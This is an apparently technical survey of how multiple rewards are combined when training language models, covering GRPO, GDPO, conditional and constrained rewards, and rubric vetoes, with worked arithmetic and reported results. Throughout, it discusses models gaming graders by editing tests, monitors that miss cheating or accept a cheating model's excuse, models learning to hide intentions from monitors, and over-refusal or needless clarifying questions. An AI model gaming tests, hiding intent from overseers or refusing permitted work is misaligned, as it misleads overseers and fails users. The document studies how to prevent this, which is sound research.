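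The same study found a similar limit when it rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on the other prompts slowed the change, but after 120 steps they still gave harmful answers to 65% of the disguised requests.

A better test would have the judge score the coding work itself. That judge would need to recognize cheating, which is difficult in large projects. The Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted "backward compatibility" as a model's reason for keeping the wrong behavior.

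On an impossible task, cheating earns the full success reward and stopping earns none, so the 0.55 in the earlier formula becomes 1. Even with no false alarms, a monitor that catches 42% of the cheating would need a weight above 2.4, and one that catches 65% would need one above 1.5. Training could also make the monitor less reliable. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor taught models to hide their intentions.

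### Whether better tests would be enough

Better tests could remove much of the problem without a separate intent term, because if cheating never earned a reward, training would not reinforce it. The ordinary coding training supports this view, since it restored the tests before grading and reduced cheating on SWE-bench.

Restricting access to tests also reduces cheating when a model is in use. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them avoided that loss. This restriction worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but models could still cheat by writing code that recognized the test.

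Even tests that no model can cheat on don't cover everything a user asks for. In the MathIF experiments, the answer checker didn't check the constraints, and nothing suggests that the models fooled it. Designers could add a check for each constraint, just as they could add a scan for outside libraries to the date converter's tests. Such a check is an intent term, even if it is part of the test suite, because it measures whether the model respected the user's limits. So for requirements that a program can check, writing better tests and adding an intent term are largely the same thing.

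Some requirements, such as keeping an explanation simple or leaving unrelated code alone, are much harder to test. For unanswerable questions, accurate grading isn't enough, because the model won't learn to stop and say a task is impossible unless some training tasks reward that. Training needs to mix those tasks with ordinary ones and reward stopping only when the task really is impossible. Otherwise, calling tasks impossible would become another easy way to earn reward.

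## Weighted sums, normalization and conditional rewards

If a model trained on the sum of two rewards learns to earn one and neglects the other, designers can change the weights, change how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages, or give one reward only to responses that also earn the other. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tried all three on the same math problems.

They gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. The length reward is similar to an intent term because a model can earn it without solving the problem, but it is only an analogue, since the researchers chose the limit and no user asked for it.

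### Normalizing each reward separately

Besides hiding which reward a rollout earned, GRPO can hide whether it earned one or both. Suppose two rewards are worth 1 point each, and GRPO compares two rollouts, the first of which earns nothing. If the second earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If it earns both, the advantages are exactly the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the version in the date converter examples. That version would give ±1.)

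Their alternative, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), computes an advantage for each reward separately and then adds them. The second rollout now gets an advantage of 0.71 if it earns one reward and 1.41 if it earns both. Finally, GDPO rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts. When Liu and colleagues left out this last step, some runs failed to converge.

Separate normalization gives a rare success more weight. The earlier group of eight had one correct fix, four needless questions and three failures. GRPO reinforces the fix 5 times as strongly as each question. With GDPO, the fix has an advantage of 3.42 and each question 0.40 before the last rescaling, so the ratio rises to almost 9. But the questions still get a positive advantage, and separate normalization can't help a group that contains no fix.

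With equal weights, GDPO also gives neither kind of response an advantage over the other when every rollout in a group earns exactly one of the two rewards. Each rollout's advantages for the two rewards are then equal and opposite, so they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues cite a three-rollout group of this kind as an example of GDPO giving nonzero advantages, but the advantages are nonzero only for each reward separately, before they are added.

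### A length limit learned in 100 steps

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three small models on a set of 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. A response earned 1 point for a correct final answer and 1 point for being at most 4,000 tokens long. Before training, the models usually wrote much longer responses than that on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

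With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell at first. Correctness later recovered, more fully with GDPO. With GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew longer, even though the average length reward stayed close to its maximum.

These are the results on AIME. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens in the test, so an answer over the limit could still count as correct:

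| Model | Untrained: correct / over limit | GRPO: correct / over limit | GDPO: correct / over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO with every model and kept more responses within the limit, but its separate normalization didn't stop the model from learning the easy reward first. On the four other test sets, where the untrained models had gone over the limit less often, accuracy mostly held steady or rose.

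The losses on AIME don't prove that these policies were lopsided, since some problems may take more than 4,000 tokens to solve. The best evidence that the models could have done better comes from changing the reward.

### Cutting the weight on length

A designer who cares more about correct answers would naturally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. On AIME:

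| Weight on length | GRPO: correct / over limit | GDPO: correct / over limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed how often the model went over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. With GRPO, accuracy rose at each step, by 3.1 points in total. But AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two means little.

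A short calculation may explain why the model responded so weakly. If length has weight w, a response that goes over the limit loses w points. Going over raises the expected reward only if the extra length raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. That is impossible with a weight of 1.0. With 0.5, the extra length has to add more than 50 percentage points, and with 0.25, more than 25. Probably few problems allow a gain as large as 50 points.

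GRPO also cancels the weight when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, for the same reason that the size of CALIF's bonus doesn't matter when every rollout meets the constraint. GDPO avoids this by applying the weights after normalizing, but the model responded to them about as weakly as it did with GRPO. The cancellation is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak response.

Some trade-offs cannot be achieved with any choice of weights, as the three-option example showed. In this experiment a low enough weight did shift the balance, but the designers could not tell from the reward how low it had to be.

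### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues then made the length reward conditional, so that a response earned it only if the answer was also correct:

| Response | Plain sum | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one, so a model that can't solve a problem can still earn a point by giving up early. Under the conditional reward, a short wrong answer earns nothing.

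The conditional reward also changes when a long answer is worthwhile. Suppose that on a hard problem a short answer is right 10% of the time and a long one 30% of the time. Under the plain sum, the short answer earns an average of 1.10 and the long one 0.30. Even with a weight of 0.25 on length, the short answer still earns more, 0.35 to 0.30. Under the conditional reward, the short answer earns 0.20 and the long one 0.30. On an easy problem, where the chances are 90% and 95%, the short answer earns 1.80 and the long one 0.95. A model trained with the conditional reward can therefore learn to use more tokens on the problems that need them.

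The results on AIME fit this reasoning. With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. It also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, an easier set, only 1.4% of answers were too long. The correctness reward also fell only slightly at the start of training.

With GRPO, the conditional reward gave a much worse trade-off. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but over-length answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.25 had given the same 53.3% with only 4.9% of answers over the limit. Averaged over all five test sets, the conditional reward left GRPO's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%, while over-length answers rose from 0.9% to 10.7%. So conditioning the easy reward isn't always better than lowering its weight, and here it helped only when combined with separate normalization.

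It is also unclear whether the conditional reward produced more answers that were both correct and short. With GDPO's plain sum, 53.1% of AIME answers were correct and only 0.2% were too long, so at least 52.9% were both correct and within the limit. With the conditional reward, the figure could be anywhere from 45.4% to 57.7%, depending on how many of the over-length answers were correct. The experiment does show that the model gave correctness a higher priority. That is an improvement for a user who merely prefers short answers, but it may not be for one who can't use an answer over 4,000 tokens.

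Liu and colleagues report that changing the length reward's weight had more predictable effects once that reward was conditional. With GRPO, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of over-length answers on AIME from 29.2% to 51.2%, and accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.8%. With GDPO, lowering the weight to 0.75 raised the over-length share from 12.3% to 31.9%, and further cuts changed little. Accuracy with GDPO was 57.7% at weights of both 1.0 and 0.25, so allowing longer answers did not improve it on this test.

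In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues added another easy reward, without a condition, to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model already had a reward for the share of tests its program passed and a conditional reward for length. The new reward gave 1 point for any program that ran without an error, even if its output was wrong. With GDPO, the model wrote fewer programs with errors, but its test pass rate fell on all four test sets, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, the pass rate rose on three of the four. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, which gives a new reward the same scale as the others and may explain why adding an easy one lowered the pass rate.

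### A format reward that the model never learned

Format is often the easier reward to earn, but a change in the training algorithm can lead a model to neglect it. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The model earned 1 point for arranging its reasoning, tool calls and reply in the required structure, and between −3 and 3 points for how closely its tool calls matched the correct ones. Before this training, the model produced the right structure only 4.74% of the time.

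Some developers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This preserves the difference between earning one reward and earning both, so it might seem to be a simpler solution than GDPO. The averages over five runs show otherwise:

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
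| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model got much better at calling tools but stopped producing the required format altogether. Its average format score over five runs is zero, so it must have abandoned the format in every run.

The different scales of the rewards probably contributed, since tool calls could change the total by 6 points and format by only 1. Without the division, a difference in format stays small even between rollouts with equally good tool calls. Training also began with few correctly formatted rollouts to reinforce. At a success rate of 4.74%, about 82% of groups of four would have no correctly formatted rollout.

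GDPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO was smaller with the 3-billion-parameter version of the model. Accuracy rose from 39.20% with GRPO to 40.87% with GDPO, and the rate of correct formatting rose from 81.64% to 82.23%.

### Lowering the weight of a mastered reward

Separate normalization can fail to reinforce a correct answer once a model earns the easy reward almost every time. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are short and wrong, and the last is long and correct. With the standard deviation used in the date converter examples, the last rollout's advantage is +3.87 for correctness and −3.87 for length. These cancel, so GDPO doesn't reinforce the only correct answer in the group.

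In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a method, SA-MRPO, that lowers the weight of a reward as the model masters it. It multiplies each weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward across the batch, as a fraction of the range from lowest to highest, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If s is 0.95 for length and 0.5 for correctness, a γ of 0.75 multiplies their weights by 0.11 and 0.59. The correct answer in the example then gets an advantage of about +1.9 before a final rescaling.

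Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a stricter length reward, which was full up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. These are the average rewards after training, from three runs of each method:

| Method | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GRPO | 0.296 | 0.973 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
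| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

The GRPO model earned almost the full length reward but got fewer answers right than the untrained model, which looks like a clear example of a lopsided policy. Adding the rewards together may not be the only cause, because the GRPO model's reward also included a format term and a KL penalty that the other methods lacked.

With higher values of γ, the model earned less of the length reward but gave more correct answers. The order of learning also changed. With GDPO, most of the gain in correctness came only when the length reward was near its maximum, while with a γ of 0.75, correctness began to improve earlier.

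Still, SA-MRPO didn't prevent a large loss of accuracy on the hardest problems. The untrained model got 50.0% right on AIME, compared with 22.2% after GDPO and 28.3% after SA-MRPO with a γ of 0.75. This loss doesn't show in SA-MRPO's average over four test sets, which was 49.9%, slightly above the untrained model's 47.8%. Some of the loss may be unavoidable if many AIME problems can't be solved in 2,048 tokens.

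In separate experiments with a 4,000-token limit, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also produced more over-length answers in 10 of the 15, though never more than 1.7%. Each result comes from a single run.

The formula assumes that a low average reward leaves room to improve. If 40% of users' requests contained constraints that no response could meet, an intent term worth 0 or 1 could never average more than 0.6, and its weight would stay high however well the model did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested a related one by setting about 30% of the length rewards to zero, regardless of length. Correctness fell by 2.1 points with SA-MRPO at a γ of 0.75 and by 5.9 points with GDPO. In this test, with one run per method, the adjustment made training less sensitive to faulty rewards.

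### A separate gradient for each reward

Designers can also combine the rewards' gradients instead of the rewards themselves. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a reward fastest. GRPO and GDPO combine the rewards into one advantage and then compute one gradient. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) computes a gradient for each reward and then combines the gradients.

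If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, ORPG (Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient) limits how far the larger one can dominate. Suppose the length gradient is nine times as large as the correctness gradient. The method computes a compromise in which it is only three times as large, and moves up to a quarter of the way toward that compromise. If the gradients conflict, ORPG leaves the correctness gradient g₁ alone and removes the part of the length gradient g₂ that opposes it:

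g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁

Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for using no more than 4,000 tokens. They then measured accuracy with three limits on how much of each response counted. The table gives averages over five test sets and three runs:

| Method | Correct at 2,048 tokens | Correct at 4,096 tokens | Correct at 8,192 tokens | Average length at 8,192 |
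|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.76% | 53.66% | 65.52% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 51.09% | 60.40% | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 51.94% | 59.00% | 59.35% | 1,392 |
| ORPG | 47.04% | 59.00% | 66.66% | 2,554 |

With 8,192 tokens, ORPG was the only training method here that didn't lower accuracy. But it only matched GDPO and did slightly worse than GRPO in the middle column, which is close to the share of answers that were both correct and within the rewarded limit. Its advantage came from longer answers. On AIME, its responses averaged 4,613 tokens, well over the limit.

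The treatment of the gradients also seems to explain little of the difference. When Fang and colleagues just added the two gradients, accuracy with 8,192 tokens was 66.04%, only 0.62 points below the full method. Both versions compared lengths only among correct answers and gave wrong answers no credit or penalty for length. This is in effect a conditional length reward, which the GRPO and GDPO comparisons apparently lacked. The condition therefore probably explains most of the 7-point gap between ORPG and GDPO.

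ORPG had a larger effect when Fang and colleagues trained the model to be helpful and safe. The model trained with ORPG scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with 5.19 and 6.70 when they just added the gradients. The two gradients rarely conflicted, so most of the gain came from stopping the larger one from dominating. However, the same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, and the researchers did not count needless refusals.

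### A separate policy for each reward

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (July 2026) go further in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* and train a policy for each reward. Their method, PRISM, also trains a negative policy to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. To choose each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' raw scores and subtracts a small multiple of the negative policy's score. The policies are all the same language model with different learned prefixes, so training on one reward can still affect the other policies through their shared parameters.

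In one experiment, the models answered multiple-choice science questions and had to put their reasoning and a single letter inside set markers. Liang and colleagues report how often a response was both correct and in the right format, which is a more direct test for a lopsided policy than two separate averages. These results are for GPQA, a set of very difficult questions:

| Model and method | Right format | Correct | Both |
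|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, untrained | 0% | 29.68% | 0% |
| with GDPO | 26.34% | 28.35% | 8.71% |
| with PRISM | 81.25% | 33.04% | 28.35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, untrained | 47.99% | 33.93% | 16.52% |
| with GDPO | 85.94% | 29.91% | 26.79% |
| with PRISM | 88.17% | 31.92% | 28.57% |

The DeepSeek model never used the format before training, so format was the hard reward to learn, and PRISM made a large difference. The Qwen model already used the format about half the time. Both methods raised its format score and lowered its accuracy, as expected when training favors the easier reward, but PRISM roughly halved the loss of accuracy.

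One of the paper's larger claims seems to rest on an arithmetic error. Liang and colleagues report that PRISM beat the best alternative by 8.0 points overall with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But the three GPQA scores they give for that model average 47.6, not the 58.45 in their table. With the corrected average, the gain is about 2.6 points.

PRISM was no better than GDPO at making correct tool calls, scoring 36.20% against 36.38% on the stricter of two measures. But when Liang and colleagues trained for correctness alone, then added a reward for format, then one for length, PRISM's correctness stayed nearly the same, while GDPO's clearly fell, much as its test pass rate had in the coding experiment.

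Designers can also change PRISM's weights after training, so if the model neglects one reward, they can adjust the balance without retraining. On one part of the tool-use test, Liang and colleagues gave one reward a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Correctness and format each scored highest when they had the largest weight, at 31.53% and 98.08% respectively. However, the system has to compute scores from every policy for every token, so with two rewards and a negative policy it does about three times the work of a single model.

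## Products, thresholds, constraints and priority orders

A weighted sum lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on the other. Designers can limit this by multiplying the terms, rewarding one only when the other is high enough, requiring a minimum average, or ranking the terms by priority.

### The three options again

The three options in the date converter example were a needless question (1.0 for intent, 0 for success), an honest attempt (0.7 and p) and gaming the grader (0.2 and 0.9). For simplicity, suppose the honest attempt always scores exactly 0.7 for intent. The average rewards are:

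| Rule | Needless question | Honest attempt | Gaming | Honest attempt is best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent plus success | 1.0 | 0.7 + p | 1.1 | p > 0.40 |
| Intent times success | 0 | 0.7p | 0.18 | p > 0.26 |
| Success, paid only if intent is at least 0.6 | 0 | p | 0 | p > 0 |
| Success, plus intent paid only after success | 0 | 1.7p | 1.08 | p > 0.64 |

Under the product, the needless question earns zero because it never succeeds at the task. OpenAI's reward for safe completions also multiplies two scores, helpfulness and safety. A designer can give intent more weight by raising it to a power. With intent squared, the honest attempt only needs p above 0.07, and the needless question still earns zero, whereas under a sum the extra weight would increase its reward.

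A product also requires both qualities in the same response. The earlier mixture of needless questions and gaming beat an honest attempt with p = 0.3 under any weighted sum, but under the product it earns about 0.07, while the honest attempt earns 0.21.

When success is 0 or 1 and intent lies between 0 and 1, taking the smaller of the two scores as the reward gives the same result as multiplying them. A failure earns 0 either way, and a success earns its intent score. The rules differ when success can be partial. If a response scores 0.9 for intent and passes 40% of the tests, the minimum is 0.4, and only passing more tests will raise it. The product is 0.36, and improving either score will raise it.

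### The direction of the condition

The last two rules in the table each make one term conditional on the other. If success counts only when intent is high enough, gaming earns nothing. If intent counts only after success, the needless question earns nothing, but the honest attempt needs p above 0.64 to beat gaming, compared with 0.40 under the plain sum. This is because the honest attempt fails more often than gaming does, and each failure now loses the intent reward too.

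Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct, which suits a task where a model could otherwise easily earn reward with short wrong answers. Making the second reward depend on task success in this way would be a poor choice for a coding task with weak tests, where a model can easily write a program that passes them dishonestly.

The threshold rule also removes the reward for a needless question, but only because it rewards only success. If the designer kept a separate reward for intent, the question would earn 1.0 again, and the honest attempt would need p above 0.3 to earn more than the question.

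The threshold has to be set correctly. At 0.15 it lets gaming through, and at 0.75 it rejects every honest attempt. The rule also gives the model no reason to improve its intent score once that score is above the threshold.

### Fewer rollouts earn anything

Strict rules can leave a model with little to learn from. Suppose 60% of a policy's rollouts ask needless questions, 30% game the grader, and 10% are honest attempts, a fifth of which work. Only 2% of rollouts earn anything under the threshold rule, so 85% of groups of eight contain no rewarded rollout and produce no update. Guo and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their double check by choosing prompts that a model sometimes passed.

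The product has a different problem under GRPO. Successful gaming makes up 27% of rollouts, each earning 0.2. About 79% of groups contain at least one such rollout but no honest success. GRPO gives the only rewarded rollout in a group the same advantage whatever the size of its reward, so most groups reinforce only gaming, even though an honest success is worth 3.5 times as much. The product makes the honest attempt the best option when p is above 0.26, but training with GRPO may not reach it. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they suggest that a threshold is safer than a product while honest successes are rare.

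### When the intent grader is wrong

A strict rule also depends heavily on the grader. Suppose success counts only if an intent grader approves the response. The grader catches gaming with probability d and wrongly rejects honest work with probability f. The honest attempt then earns p(1 − f) on average and gaming earns 0.9(1 − d), so the honest attempt is best when

p > 0.9(1 − d) / (1 − f)

With a perfect grader, honest work earns more than gaming at any positive p. If the grader catches half the gaming and rejects a fifth of honest work, p has to exceed 0.56. At p = 0.35, the honest attempt earns 0.28 and gaming earns 0.45. Even without false alarms, p would have to exceed about 0.52 with the weakest of Zhong and colleagues' SWE-bench monitors and about 0.32 with the strongest.

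A wrongful veto also affects the update directly. Suppose a group contains one honest fix that the grader rejects, one gamed solution that it approves, and six failures. The gamed solution gets an advantage of +2.65, and the honest fix gets −0.38, the same as the failures. If the rewards were summed, the honest fix would still have earned its point for success.

Requiring many separate approvals increases the chance that a grading error will reject a good response. If a response meets ten criteria and the grader judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, the response passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

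### Vetoes in rubric rewards

Much of the recent evidence on strict rules comes from rubrics, checklists that a judging model uses to grade a response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways of turning a checklist into a reward. The judge can check each criterion separately, with a program adding up the weighted results, or it can read the whole list and give one overall score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares these methods with vetoes while keeping the wording of the criteria the same. Its setting resembles that of intent and success, since one medical checklist can mix crucial decisions with easy extras. If the scores are added together, a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as correctly deciding that a patient needs urgent care.

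The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and measured two things. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the training didn't use, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. These are averages over three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
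| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, where all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric, the study's own method, rewrites the checklist as two to five groups of criteria, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A response earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. In response to "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, while the ProRubric model wrote about 5,300 and met both.

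When a group of criteria earns points only if all of them are met, meeting an easy one is worth little if the model usually misses the important decision in the same group. Suppose a group has one easy criterion and two others, which the model meets independently of each other. If it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the easy one earns the group's points 81% of the time. If it meets each of them 20% of the time, meeting the easy one earns the points 4% of the time.

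The effect was visible before any training, when the researchers edited 300 answers and recorded how the rewards changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points, so an answer could lose its key recommendation, add a medical term and get a higher weighted sum than before.

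This is good evidence against adding up separate criteria in this setting, but weaker evidence for strict vetoes. One overall score worked as well as ProRubric, and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within groups reached 36.3 for appropriateness. All the trained models in the table scored well below the starting model on appropriateness, although the starting model met fewer of the detailed criteria. ProRubric still adds points across groups, so extra material can raise the score, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the starting model's. Imitating example responses without reinforcement learning gave an appropriateness score of 66.3, higher than any of these rewards produced.

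In the single-group version, strictness made all rewards identical within about two thirds of the GRPO groups. The model learned nothing from those groups, which may explain this version's lower coverage.

The results also varied by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewritten criteria recovered 7.5. In writing, the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so adding up criteria isn't always harmful.

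Other rubric rewards differ in how much a violation cancels:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.
- *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, cancels the credit for both the answer and the checklist if the response makes a listed mistake.
- *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of agents, gives a penalty score only to the part of the rubric that contains the violation, so good scores elsewhere can still partly make up for it.
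- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps which criteria depend on others and adjusts their scores accordingly.

Changing the weights on the criteria may not be enough, and in the medical study it left appropriateness at 25.3. One difficulty is that a judge's scores can give criteria unequal influence even when their weights are equal. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, write the average gap between a judge's scores for responses that meet criterion k and those that don't as

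Δₖ = E[score | met] − E[score | not met]

If the gap in scores is 10 for one criterion and 2 for another, the first has five times the influence under equal weights. Dividing each criterion's scores by its gap removes this imbalance, but it made rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors. Reducing each score to yes or no lowered the share to 31.41%, because many responses then tied. Fan and colleagues instead keep the graded scores but cap how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses.

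### A penalty that adjusts during training

Designers can also set a minimum for one term and let training find the weight needed to reach it. In the date converter example, suppose the goal is to maximize success while keeping average intent at 0.6 or more. The reward is success + λ × intent, and after each policy update the system changes λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.6 − average intent)

The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when intent is too low and falls when intent is above the minimum. Real systems take smaller steps. With p = 0.4, and a policy that fully switches to the best option each time, training would go like this:

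| λ | Needless question | Honest attempt | Gaming | Policy's choice | Average intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Gaming | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.98 | Gaming | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.06 | Gaming | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.14 | Honest attempt | 0.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.12 | Honest attempt | 0.7 |

Once λ drops below 1.0, gaming becomes the best option again and λ goes back up. The best policy that meets the minimum makes honest attempts 80% of the time and games the grader the other 20%. Its average intent is exactly 0.6 and its success rate is 50%, compared with 40% for always making an honest attempt.

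The result is worse at p = 0.3, where the best policy asks a needless question half the time and games the grader the other half. It meets the minimum and succeeds 45% of the time without ever making an honest attempt. The constraint sets the weight automatically, but the reward at any moment is still a weighted sum, so it can't favor an option that no weighted sum favors.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) used this method to balance helpfulness and safety. It trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, with costs above zero for harmful responses. Its designers first wrote a constraint that every response had to satisfy, but this was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead:

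maximize E[R], subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where d controls how strict the limit is. Training alternates between updating the policy on R − λC and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for images and text, updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps the penalty positive, and uses a moving average of the cost.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the final model more helpful than the starting one. Some of the improvement may have come from new data and adversarial prompts that the researchers added between rounds.

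The comparison with fixed weights on harm is more relevant. The researchers tried seven, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable penalty, according to GPT-4's judgments. In theory, a fixed weight can have the same optimum as the constraint, so the advantage may come from changing the weight as the model learns, or the researchers may not have tried the best fixed weight.

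A second experiment found little difference. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, inferred what a model had learned to optimize by comparing its responses with those of its starting model. They identified features of the inferred reward that were unusually strong in known bad examples, including refusal templates and hedging phrases. They then retrained the model in several ways:

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
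|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Unwanted features removed from the reward | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Fixed penalty on unwanted features | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Adjustable penalty on unwanted features | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The adjustable penalty greatly reduced over-refusal but did no better than the fixed one. With it, Beigi and colleagues didn't have to choose the penalty's strength by hand, although they still had to choose a limit. Finding the unwanted features also required examples of the failure, so this method can't catch a problem that nobody has noticed.

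A constraint can also limit the reward that is too easy to earn. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) studies rewards made up of several simpler ones. Raising one of these may improve responses at first, but beyond some point a higher score no longer means a better response. The paper uses multipliers to keep each component reward within its useful range. For example, if a reward for short answers stops being useful at 200 words, training would stop pushing for anything shorter.

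Finding these points takes extra work, such as training a model on the reward without a KL penalty and plotting its scores against a more trusted measure of quality. The points also depend on how the rewards are correlated, so a designer can't always find each one separately. The method uses a smooth function to keep each multiplier between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that the smooth function makes the multipliers slow to change after the model reaches or misses a target, and uses a simple cutoff instead.

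Later work has tried to address two other weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet the average limit, and tries to provide a high-confidence guarantee. Meeting an average limit also guarantees little about individual responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of just the average.

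The second weakness is instability, because the policy and the penalty keep changing in response to each other. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticizes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than ordinary training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the penalty adjustable and claims to prove that the final policy converges.

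### Putting the rewards in order

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, compares options on the most important term and uses the next one only to break ties. In the date converter example, putting intent first selects the needless question, and putting success first selects gaming unless p exceeds 0.9. Either order produces a lopsided policy by design. If options only have to reach 0.6 on intent and are then compared on success, the honest attempt is best at any positive p, as under the threshold rule.

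Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, use an order of this kind to choose who teaches a model. Their method, LMOPD, first trains several specialists from the same starting model, each on a different reward. A student model then learns from them:

1. The student writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. The system checks each solution for correctness, then reasoning quality, then conciseness. A wrong answer fails the first check. For graded qualities, a solution fails if it scores below the group's average.
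3. The first failed check determines which specialist teaches the student on that solution. If the solution passes every check, there is no correction.
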